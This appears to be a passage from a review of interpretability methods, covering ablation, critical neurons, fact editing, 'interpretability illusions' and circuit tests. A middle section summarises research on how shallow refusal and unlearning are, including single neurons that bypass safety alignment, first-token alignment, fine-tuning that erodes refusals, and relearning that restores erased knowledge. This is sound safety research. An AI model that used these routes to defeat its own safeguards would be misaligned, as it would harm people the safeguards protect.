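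The models lost every ability at once, including the ability to write a sentence, so the result is not evidence that these neurons have a special role in arithmetic. A researcher who tested only arithmetic might have missed this and called them "arithmetic neurons". The result also doesn't show that only a few parts of a model perform any of these tasks.

### Massive activations and super weights

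Researchers had found similar weak points before. Qin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kovaleva and colleagues, which found that disabling a few outlying weights could seriously harm a language model. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described *massive activations*, extremely large values that appear at fixed positions and persist from layer to layer. In 2025, Yu and colleagues reported *super weights*, single parameters whose removal can be catastrophic. Super weights are in the same compressing step of the MLP as most critical neurons.

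Together, these findings suggest a mechanism for the collapse:

1. An early MLP adds an extreme value to the residual stream at one token, and the value persists through later layers.
2. Before each later attention block or MLP, the model divides the stream by its overall size. The extreme value makes up most of that size, so the division shrinks everything else at that position.
3. An attention head must distribute a total weight of 1 among the tokens, even when it has nothing useful to move. Many heads then attend to the token with the extreme value, which researchers call an *attention sink*, and add very little to the stream.
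4. Without the extreme value, the division shrinks the other values much less, and the heads may spread their attention over ordinary tokens. Later layers then receive inputs far outside their normal range, and their errors add up.

Suppose a stream has 4,096 values, of which one is 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1. Their root mean square is about 15.7, so normalization shrinks the ordinary values to a magnitude of about 0.06. If the extreme value falls to zero, the root mean square drops to about 1 and the ordinary values keep their size, so the next component receives them about 16 times as large as usual.

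Qin and colleagues' experiments don't establish this mechanism for their critical neurons, but one of them fits it. The researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by different factors instead of always setting them to zero:

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
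| 0 | 3.9 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 26 | 126 |

Halving the activations did little harm, and reversing their signs did far less harm than removing them. The models seem to depend more on these activations being large than on their exact values. The same neurons were also critical for English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish text, which suggests that they play a general supporting role.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the mechanism. Silencing up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations caused much less damage than silencing the critical neurons, which suggests that large activations alone don't make a neuron critical. Qin and colleagues also removed the normalization steps from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one layer at a time, and the model still collapsed when they silenced its critical neurons. They concluded that unstable normalization was not the cause,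 but this test is fairly weak because each trial left normalization working in all the other layers. They left a possible connection with attention sinks to future research.

### Two forced moves on one Sudoku board

An ablation is much more informative if a closely matched behavior survives it. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) included such a control in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, which studies an eight-layer transformer they trained to solve Sudoku. The player must fill a 9-by-9 grid so that each row, column and 3-by-3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9. A move is forced when only one digit can go in an empty cell. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

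In the last MLP, the researchers found 91 neurons that become active when a particular cell has only one possible digit. Each of the 81 cells has one or two such neurons. On 1,000 boards with two forced moves, the researchers ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, replacing their activations with averages. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other forced move rose by 0.66.

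This comparison rules out general damage. The two moves shared the same board, earlier layers and rule, so an ablation that disrupted the whole model should have harmed both, but it harmed only the move in the cell with the ablated neurons. The critical-neuron experiments had no surviving behavior to compare with the lost ones.

The control doesn't show that these neurons work out which digit is correct. When active, each raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount. The correct digit already ranked first among the nine in 98.77% of forced moves before the signal reached the last MLP, and ablating neurons there can't alter what earlier layers have computed. The neurons therefore seem to act as a gate near the output, which is one meaning of "shallow". Activating them artificially would test whether opening the gate is enough to produce a move, since boosting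 all nine digits almost equally can't supply the answer.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found similar specificity earlier in the network. Three attention heads each helped prevent repeated digits in one region of the board, such as a box or a group of columns. Ablating one of these heads raised the logits of illegal digits in its region by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered those in a comparable region. All these results come from one small model trained on one kind of puzzle.

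In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, ablated those neurons, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

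The separation between domains was clearest for language. Ablating the neurons for one language task reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The models then made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. For social reasoning, the difference was smaller, with reductions of 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it. These results are evidence that some neurons matter much more to one domain than to others, but not that the domains are simple, since 0.1% of the neurons in a large model is still a large number.

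### Locating facts and editing them

Researchers sometimes edit part of a model, rather than remove it, to produce a new behavior they have chosen. If the edit works, they may conclude that the edited part stores the relevant information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

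They located the facts with *causal tracing*. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.92. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduces the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP outputs in several neighboring layers at one token and measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

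Hase and colleagues mostly edited with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Its developers had used causal tracing to choose the layer to edit. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 in layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, and close to zero in most other layers.

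The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. Tracing explained so little partly because editing success varied little between facts. Edits scored above 96% on average in every tested layer except the last.

The high success rate does not fully explain why tracing added so little. The researchers also tried other editing methods and four further tasks, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model answer a noisy prompt correctly. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in the noisy-prompt task, which most resembles the tracing procedure itself.

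Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and that only some of them do. An edit to one layer might then override information gathered in others. They acknowledge, as a difficulty for this idea, that layers are not interchangeable and that a later layer depends on the right input from earlier ones. They still consider causal tracing useful for studying where a model carries information, but that is a different question from where an edit will change its answer. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters.

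### Edits at random attention heads

A successful edit at a suspected location is weak evidence that the behavior is located there unless edits elsewhere do worse. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch made this comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had selected the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful.

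Wang and Veitch first applied the same kind of edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked much better, and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. But the researchers had calculated the edits from the same activity they used to select the heads, and the random heads might have done badly only because this method produced poor edits for them. The comparison was therefore weaker evidence that the selected heads were special than it seemed.

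They therefore searched for the best edit at each location. Using 6,560 pairs of true and false answers, they trained a small adjustment to the outputs of the heads being tested. Adjusting the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training an adjustment across the whole model, but adjusting random heads often worked just as well.

Sixteen heads might offer so much room for change that almost any set of sixteen would work. To test this, Wang and Veitch trained edits at 24 random heads, one head at a time. Five of the edits were as effective as adjusting the whole model, although none of the five heads had activity that distinguished true answers from false ones well. If the sample is representative, around 200 of the model's heads would work, but 24 is too few for a precise estimate.

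Each single-head edit could change the output of only one head, but it used 4,096 learned numbers to set its strength based on the activity of all 32 heads in the layer. Training on thousands of answers could store a lot of information in those numbers, so an edit's success need not reflect anything the head did before the edit.

The originally selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers rather than the answers it writes. Wang and Veitch think the heads may have some special connection to what the model "knows", but they don't regard the advantage as rigorous evidence. They conclude that a successful edit, by itself, provides little or no evidence about where a behavior is located in a model. They studied only one behavior in one model, but a clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference is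 unreliable.

### Dormant routes

An edit can even change a behavior through a part of the model that normally has no role in it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers copy activity from one prompt to another along a single direction.

Suppose that a layer outputs two numbers and that later layers use only the second. The output is (1, 0) for one prompt and (−1, 0) for another. Copying the whole output from the first prompt to the second has no effect on the model's answer, because the second number stays at 0. But suppose that a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The outputs have components of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the second prompt's output becomes

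$$(-1, 0) + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value neither prompt produces, and the model's answer may change. The first number differs between the prompts but is *disconnected* from the answer. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it can affect the answer but normally stays the same. The diagonal direction combines the two, so a difference in the first activates the second.

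In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in GPT-2 Small. They used the task in which the model has to name the person who receives an object, and looked for a direction that represents which of the two names came first. They searched for one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Copying activity between prompts with the names in opposite orders gave these results:

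| What the researchers copied | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP activity | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the MLP's entire activity slightly increased the right name's lead, but copying one direction within it nearly halved the lead. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, and other experiments supported the conclusion that the model normally uses it. The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a strong effect. Random weights contain nothing the model learned about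 names, so the success of such an edit doesn't show that the original layer had learned anything about them.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect with 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. They connected it to fact editing with a short piece of algebra. Let $u$ be the MLP's internal activity at the last token of the subject, and let $W$ be the weights that convert it to the MLP's output. Copying along a direction $v$ adds $cv$ to $u$, where $c$ is the difference between the two prompts along $v$. The same output results from a permanent change to the weights:

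$$W' = W + ab^\top, \qquad a = cWv, \qquad b^\top u = 1$$

because $W'u = Wu + cWv = W(u + cv)$. ROME makes changes of this form. An edit could therefore insert a false fact by opening a dormant route in a layer that never stored the true one, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers. The algebra proves that such edits exist, but not that ROME usually works this way.

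### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues called these misleading results "interpretability illusions". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label and regarded the results as facts about how networks distribute information. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

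One of their objections is that the test can reject a direction that the model uses. They considered a tiny network that copies its input to its output through one hidden unit. Copying along that unit's direction changed the output from 1 to 5, as it should. After they removed the direction's disconnected part, the output rose only to 1.8, so by this test the correct direction seemed to be an illusion.

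That result depends on the length of the remaining direction. The formula for copying along a direction requires a length of 1, but Wu and colleagues left this one shorter. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is again 5 and the direction passes the test. They mention that the original code rescales, but they expected this to strengthen their objection. They are still right that a direction can be partly disconnected and yet belong to the model's normal computation.

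Their criticism of the measurements is stronger. The direction in the MLP reversed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. The right name's lead can shrink by a large percentage without changing any answers. For example, if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but it is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that the effect is substantial for a single component.

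Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiment with facts was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer. Makelov and colleagues agree that the effect seems strongest when a direction fits a small set of examples too closely. Testing a direction on new facts would show whether it represents anything more general.

The two groups agree about where the model represents the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found in the residual stream produced the intended answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the direction in the MLP. Most of the information entered through the attention heads in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, because a dormant route is easier to mistake for a real one in a component that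 the model can bypass.

### The choice of replacement value

An ablation's result can also depend on the replacement value. Besides zero, the part's average output and its output on a random prompt (*resampled ablation*), researchers may use the constant that does the least harm (*optimal ablation*). Four imaginary parts of different models show how much the choice can matter:

- Part A always outputs 10, and the model fails if the value is below 5.
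- Part B outputs 1 or −1 equally often, and the sign determines which of two answers the model gives. At 0, the model guesses.
- Part C outputs 3 or −3 equally often. The model ignores the sign but fails if the value is between −2 and 2.
- Part D outputs 0 on 60% of prompts and a different value on each of the rest. The model is right only if it receives the exact value for that prompt.

If every model is always right when intact, the ablations produce these error rates:

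| Part | Zero | Average | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 40% | 100% | 64% | 40% |

Each method ranks the parts differently. A looks essential under zero ablation and useless under the other three, because the model depends on a large value from A, but that value carries no information about the prompt. For D, resampling does more harm than the best constant because it often substitutes a value that belongs to another prompt. Averaging does even more harm because D never produces the average value.

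Zero ablation tests whether the model can work without any output from the part. Optimal ablation measures how much the model loses when the part's output no longer varies with the prompt. A part can therefore be essential under zero ablation even when optimal ablation shows that it carries no information about the prompt.

The critical neurons may resemble A or C, since halving their activations or reversing their signs did much less damage than setting them to zero. If their activations are similar on all text, replacing them with averages should do little harm, even though zeroing them destroys the model. Qin and colleagues only scaled the original activations, so they didn't test this. Han and colleagues mainly replaced activations with values from an altered version of each problem, but they got similar results with averages and zeros, so the difference they found between domains is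 unlikely to come from their choice of replacement value.

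## Claims that refusal and unlearning are shallow

Developers train language models to refuse requests for dangerous help. They do this mostly in *post-training*, the stage that turns a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant. Researchers call a model *aligned* once it has had this training. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports individual neurons in seven models that each control whether the model refuses, and concludes that safety training is not robustly distributed across a model's weights.

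The finding is good evidence of a bottleneck on what these models express. It also identifies a weakness wherever outsiders can alter a model's weights, such as when a developer has published them.

To refuse well, a model has to recognize that a request is harmful, and a gate on refusal could depend on a few parts of the model or a great many to do that. The finding doesn't show which, or how the model handles borderline requests, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. It also doesn't predict how well the model holds up against people who can only type requests to it. Even the location of the behavior is less certain than it seems, since editing one part of a model can change a behavior that part doesn't normally produce. Other researchers have measured the depth of refusal more directly.

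### Depth by position in the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. This sense of the word concerns position in the text, not the number of parts or layers involved. They compared aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a ready-made harmful answer. At each token $k$ of the answer, they calculated how much the two versions' predictions differed:

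$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and $\pi$ gives the probability of every possible next token. The result is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. It was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training mostly affected the start of the answer.

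A model trained this way can look perfectly safe, because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

If training reduces the probability of starting a harmful answer to zero, the model never gives one, even if it would always finish an answer it had started. But this training doesn't teach the model to stop partway through.

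Base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and base Gemma to 85.4%, but the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% when the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. The aligned versions began more than 96% of their answers with such stock phrases, so post-training could have achieved much of its effect by making those phrases more likely.

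Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse. When training instead scores a model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

They tested this explanation by giving the aligned Llama model further training that included 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. The model's predictions then differed from the base model's much further into the answer. It also withstood several kinds of attack better, which is evidence that the short reach of the original training had been a cause of weakness. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

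An effect on only a few tokens can still take a lot of processing to produce. The first word of a refusal depends on the whole request, which has passed through every layer of the network by then. A chat model that answers immediately has to determine whether to refuse before it writes anything, so the effect should be somewhat concentrated in the first few tokens.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If there were two chains, one always leading to refusal and the other always to compliance, the scores would have a standard deviation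 of 0.5 overall but 0 within each chain.

Fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the chain was complete. The researchers then looked at 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences of the chain usually determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason about safety rules, the outcome emerged more gradually.

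Earlier researchers found that refusal in ordinary chat models depends on a single direction, and that removing it does little harm to other abilities. In the reasoning models, the same intervention was less reliable and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. So a result about refusal in one kind of model may not apply to another.

### The layers that carry refusal

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, asked which weights are enough to give a model refusals it lacks. They used two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each pair had a safety-trained model and one with the same architecture but no safety training, and they copied selected weights from the first into the second.

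Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that one safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying nothing would therefore produce no refusals, and copying everything would produce 100. They also used 100 harmless requests on which the two models disagreed, to measure unwanted refusals:

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
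| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Attention and MLPs, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLPs, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLPs, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLPs clearly account for more of the refusal behavior than the attention heads, but for at least 31 of the harmful requests, neither set of weights was enough by itself.

Zong and colleagues also searched for the most important layers by adding MLPs in blocks of four layers, choosing the most helpful block each time. All six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark, chose layers 8 to 11 first. Those layers alone restored only 13 of the 100 refusals, so the agreement between searches doesn't show strong concentration.

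The blocks also depended on each other. Layers 16 to 19 alone restored at most 7 refusals, but together with layers 8 to 11 they restored 29. In the other pair of models, the eight blocks restored a total of 3 refusals out of 30 on one benchmark when the researchers copied them separately, and 21 when they copied all eight together. In the 100-request test, though, adding a seventh block reduced the number of restored refusals from 64 to 61.

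So layers 8 to 11 matter more than other blocks of the same size, but most of the refusals appear only when many more layers are copied. The method also can't locate anything the two models share. If the untrained model already recognizes harmful requests but answers them anyway, the copied weights only have to connect that recognition to a refusal.

### How training methods change the concentration

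How concentrated refusal is depends partly on how developers train it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: imitating example answers, imitating examples that also include reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers then copied activity between runs on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests to estimate how much each component promoted or suppressed refusal. They also tested each model on 420 harmful requests, many of them disguised, and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The results for two of the models were:

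| Model and training | Components with the largest effects | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation | One attention head, which suppresses refusal | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | One MLP in the last layer | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, preferences | Spread across MLPs | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, imitation | Evenly spread | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Uneven, mainly MLPs | 7.9% | 0.8% |
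| Gemma, preferences | Evenly spread | 0.0% | 31.6% |

How concentrated the effects are poorly predicts how well these models refuse. Of the three Gemma models, the two with evenly spread effects had the best and the worst results on harmful requests. The Llama model with one dominant MLP answered far fewer harmful requests than the version trained by imitation, but on another set of 2,000 adversarial requests the rates were close, at 45.3% and 47.8% respectively.

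"Evenly spread" applies only to the components that the researchers examined closely, which came from the five layers with the largest effects. But another result also fits the description. When they pushed a single attention head in the imitation-trained Gemma toward refusal, the model's behavior hardly changed, which they compared to the Hydra effect.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a method that spreads refusal across many components, preserves the model's other abilities, and lets developers correct mistakes with small edits. None of the three methods achieved all three aims. The first and last aims also conflict to some extent, because if small edits can correct a mechanism, they can also damage it.

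### Why fixed refusals are easily overwritten

Refusal can also be shallow in that further training easily reverses it. Models often lose some of their refusals when developers train them on new tasks, even if the examples are harmless. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute this to the stock wording of refusals. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". The most common opening among its answers to ordinary requests appeared in only about 1% of them.

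To see how a model learns such phrases, the researchers trained it to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a safe answer tailored to the request. It learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and produced them for new harmful requests too, so learning the fixed refusal was much like learning to repeat an arbitrary string.

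The gradient norm, roughly how hard a training example pushes on the model's weights, was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string, 26.2 for a fixed explanation and 7.3 for a tailored answer. A tailored answer needs little change because it is close to what the model would already write. This measurement used only four requests and the model's final step, and it can't separate the effects of an answer's length, relevance and familiarity.

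The practical test was whether safe behavior lasted. The researchers measured how often three models gave harmful answers immediately after safety training, and again after further training on ordinary, harmless instructions:

| Model | Fixed refusals, before and after | Tailored answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3%, 74.8% | 28.8%, 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9%, 86.5% | 10.5%, 70.1% |
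| Llama-3-8B | 41.9%, 79.8% | 35.1%, 60.6% |

After the further training, all three models were safer with tailored answers than with fixed refusals, but every model still gave harmful answers more than half the time. Tailored answers made the increase in harmful answers much smaller only in Llama, where the rate rose by 26 percentage points instead of 38. The difference was slight in Mistral, and Qwen's rate rose more with tailored answers (30 points) than with fixed refusals (26). Tailored answers therefore improved safety before the further training more reliably than they reduced the harm done by that training.

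Qi and colleagues had proposed training a model to recover partway through a harmful answer, but this did not work reliably either. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with fixed refusals, Mistral gave fewer harmful answers immediately after safety training, but Qwen and Llama gave considerably more. The researchers suggest that examples containing the start of a harmful answer can also teach a model to produce one.

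### Suppressing a French feature

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to withhold that knowledge. Researchers call this *unlearning*. One approach uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity $h$ into a small number of *features*. Leaving aside a constant, the result is

$$h = \sum_f a_f d_f + r$$

where $d_f$ is the direction for feature $f$, $a_f$ is how active the feature is, and $r$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), typically only hundreds of features are active at once, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. Changing the features leaves $r$ untouched, so information there survives.

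*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) measured success by how much a model's accuracy fell on multiple-choice biology questions and how little it fell on other subjects. A fall in accuracy could mean that the model has lost a fact, or that it still has the fact but no longer uses it to answer.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) suppressed a single feature specific to French in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French, but it still understood French and scored as well as before on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Someone who checked only whether the model wrote in French might have concluded that it had lost its French, or that its French depended on very little.

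The paper's title calls the intervention "shallow" because it changed what the model wrote but left its knowledge of French in place, whereas people who call refusal shallow are describing the behavior. Both claims start from a result in which changing one component stops a behavior. The French experiment supports a more specific conclusion because it also tested the abilities that might have survived.

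The feature probably helps select the output language. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer of two earlier Gemma models switched their output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French, with up to 90% success. One feature's setting holds too little information to encode a language, so the models must already have been able to write in those languages.

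*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) argues that language models merge reading and writing into a single entangled code, which seems to contradict the French result. The paper compares how much ablating one attention head or sublayer at a time damages comprehension and production, but it withdraws both of its summary measures because of flaws in them. The two views are compatible if a model uses the same knowledge of French to read and write, and a separate switch to choose its output language.

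### Relearning tests

A *relearning test* checks for hidden knowledge more directly. Researchers train the model briefly after unlearning and measure what knowledge it recovers. The test is convincing only if this training could not itself have taught the model that knowledge.

Suppose a model learned the birthdays of 1,000 unrelated people and developers then made it unlearn them. Researchers retrain it on 100 of the birthdays and ask for the other 900. One person's birthday does not help predict another's, so a model that had lost them would get two or three right by guessing. If it gets 700 right, about 6,000 bits of information that were not in the retraining data must have remained in the weights.

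With most knowledge, retraining a model on one part also teaches it some of the rest. If a model was trained to unlearn French, retraining it on some French sentences teaches vocabulary and grammar that help with others, so some of the improvement would be new learning. To separate that from what the model retained, researchers need a comparison model that never learned French. If the comparison model needs 50,000 sentences to reach a level that the retrained model reaches after 50, most of the difference comes from what the retrained model had kept. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out that training such a comparison model from scratch for every case is impractical at scale, and instead proposes checking whether researchers can restore the relevant features inside the existing model.

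Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that simple retraining can bring back erased concepts. When they looked inside unlearned models, the internal features still clearly separated the classes that the models were supposed to have forgotten. Unlearning had mainly changed the fit between those features and the final step that turns them into an answer. This is direct evidence for one meaning of "shallow", a gate near the output, because the earlier stages still separated the classes while the answer was missing.

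For unlearning, a small intervention does support a strong conclusion. If retraining quickly recovers the information, it was still in the model and the unlearning was incomplete. Slow recovery is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a different kind of retraining might bring it back sooner.

The conclusion doesn't apply to refusal in general. If a model soon gives harmful answers again after retraining, it evidently kept the relevant knowledge, but developers who train a model to refuse usually don't expect it to lose that knowledge.

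### The case for "shallow" and its limits

The case for calling refusal shallow is strongest when refusal is judged as a safeguard. People deliberately try to get past refusals, and they look for the weakest point. If one small change defeats a safeguard, an attacker who can make that change can ignore the rest of it, however elaborate. Defenders therefore need to know the smallest change that breaks the safeguard.

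Besides the results on position, stock phrases and retraining, there is evidence that safety depends on a small part of a model. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the regions critical to safety made up about 3% of a model's parameters. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that 5% of neurons can account for more than 90% of the causal effect on safety. A simple explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training only adds a thin control over whether a model expresses dangerous knowledge it already has. A developer who has published a model's weights can't later strengthen the safeguards in copies that other people hold.

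This is a good argument that refusal in many current models is easy to reverse for someone who can change the weights, but the claim that refusal is a thin control goes further than the evidence. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept that localized refusal mechanisms support the idea that some refusal behavior is modular. They don't think this shows that "safety as a whole is merely an appended filter", or that post-training changes only a model's style.

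They make the same point about Qi and colleagues' findings, which don't show that all aligned models share one structure or that control of the first few tokens explains every successful attack. They conclude that studies of particular models can't justify a general distinction between "deep" and "shallow" alignment. The variation between training methods and between chat and reasoning models supports their caution.

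Ulurmak and Kurban also warn against comparing models without accounting for access. Outsiders can inspect and alter a model with published weights in ways they can't with one available only through a company's service. Researchers may therefore find more failures in open models partly because they are easier to test. To interpret an attack's success rate, a reader needs to know what access the attacker had, how many attempts they made and who judged the answers.

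The survey recommends combining studies of a model's internals with tests of its behavior, including persistent attacks, harmless requests that it should not refuse, and ordinary tasks. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. A hosted model could have a single neuron that gates refusal and still refuse reliably, because its users can't access that neuron. The imitation-trained Gemma model had no dominant component among those the researchers tested, yet it answered 31% of the harmful requests that people could have typed.

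## Experiments that measure robustness with many interventions

Suppose a researcher disables three attention heads and a language model stops giving the right name in a sentence. Disabling any three heads might have had the same effect, the model might no longer be able to write at all, or it might recover after a little more training. Ruling out these possibilities takes further interventions, which together can show how much damage the behavior survives.

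### Random changes of equal size

If random changes do as much harm as a chosen change of the same size, the chosen parts have no special importance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison for six tasks in five language models. They tested *circuits*, the small sets of components that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. For each circuit, they drew a random set from the rest of the model with the same numbers of attention heads and MLPs. They treated a circuit as important only to the extent that removing it reduced accuracy more than removing the random set did. This extra loss was clear for five tasks but small for true-or-false logic problems.

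Randomly chosen parts of a model sometimes matter more than deliberately chosen ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells and ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. Interfering with the top-ranked heads left a prediction score at about 0.704, while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly, to 0.697.

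Intervening on the same number of parts can do very different amounts of damage. To account for this in their backup test, Gong and colleagues started with 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept for comparison the 16 that best matched the name movers in harm to the task, total change in the model's output, and depth in the network.

### A curve of effect against size

The smallest breaking change is only one point on a curve. Imagine two systems with 101 parts each. One needs a gate and any one of 100 interchangeable routes, and the other is a chain that needs every part. Removing one well-chosen part breaks either system, but random removals affect them very differently:

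| Parts removed at random | Chance of breaking the gate with 100 routes | Chance of breaking the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |

Testing many sizes also guards against a result that holds only at the size the researcher happened to choose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections. At each size, they replace the activity outside the circuit with activity from a contrasting prompt and calculate

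$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model favors the right answer, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that hinder the task.

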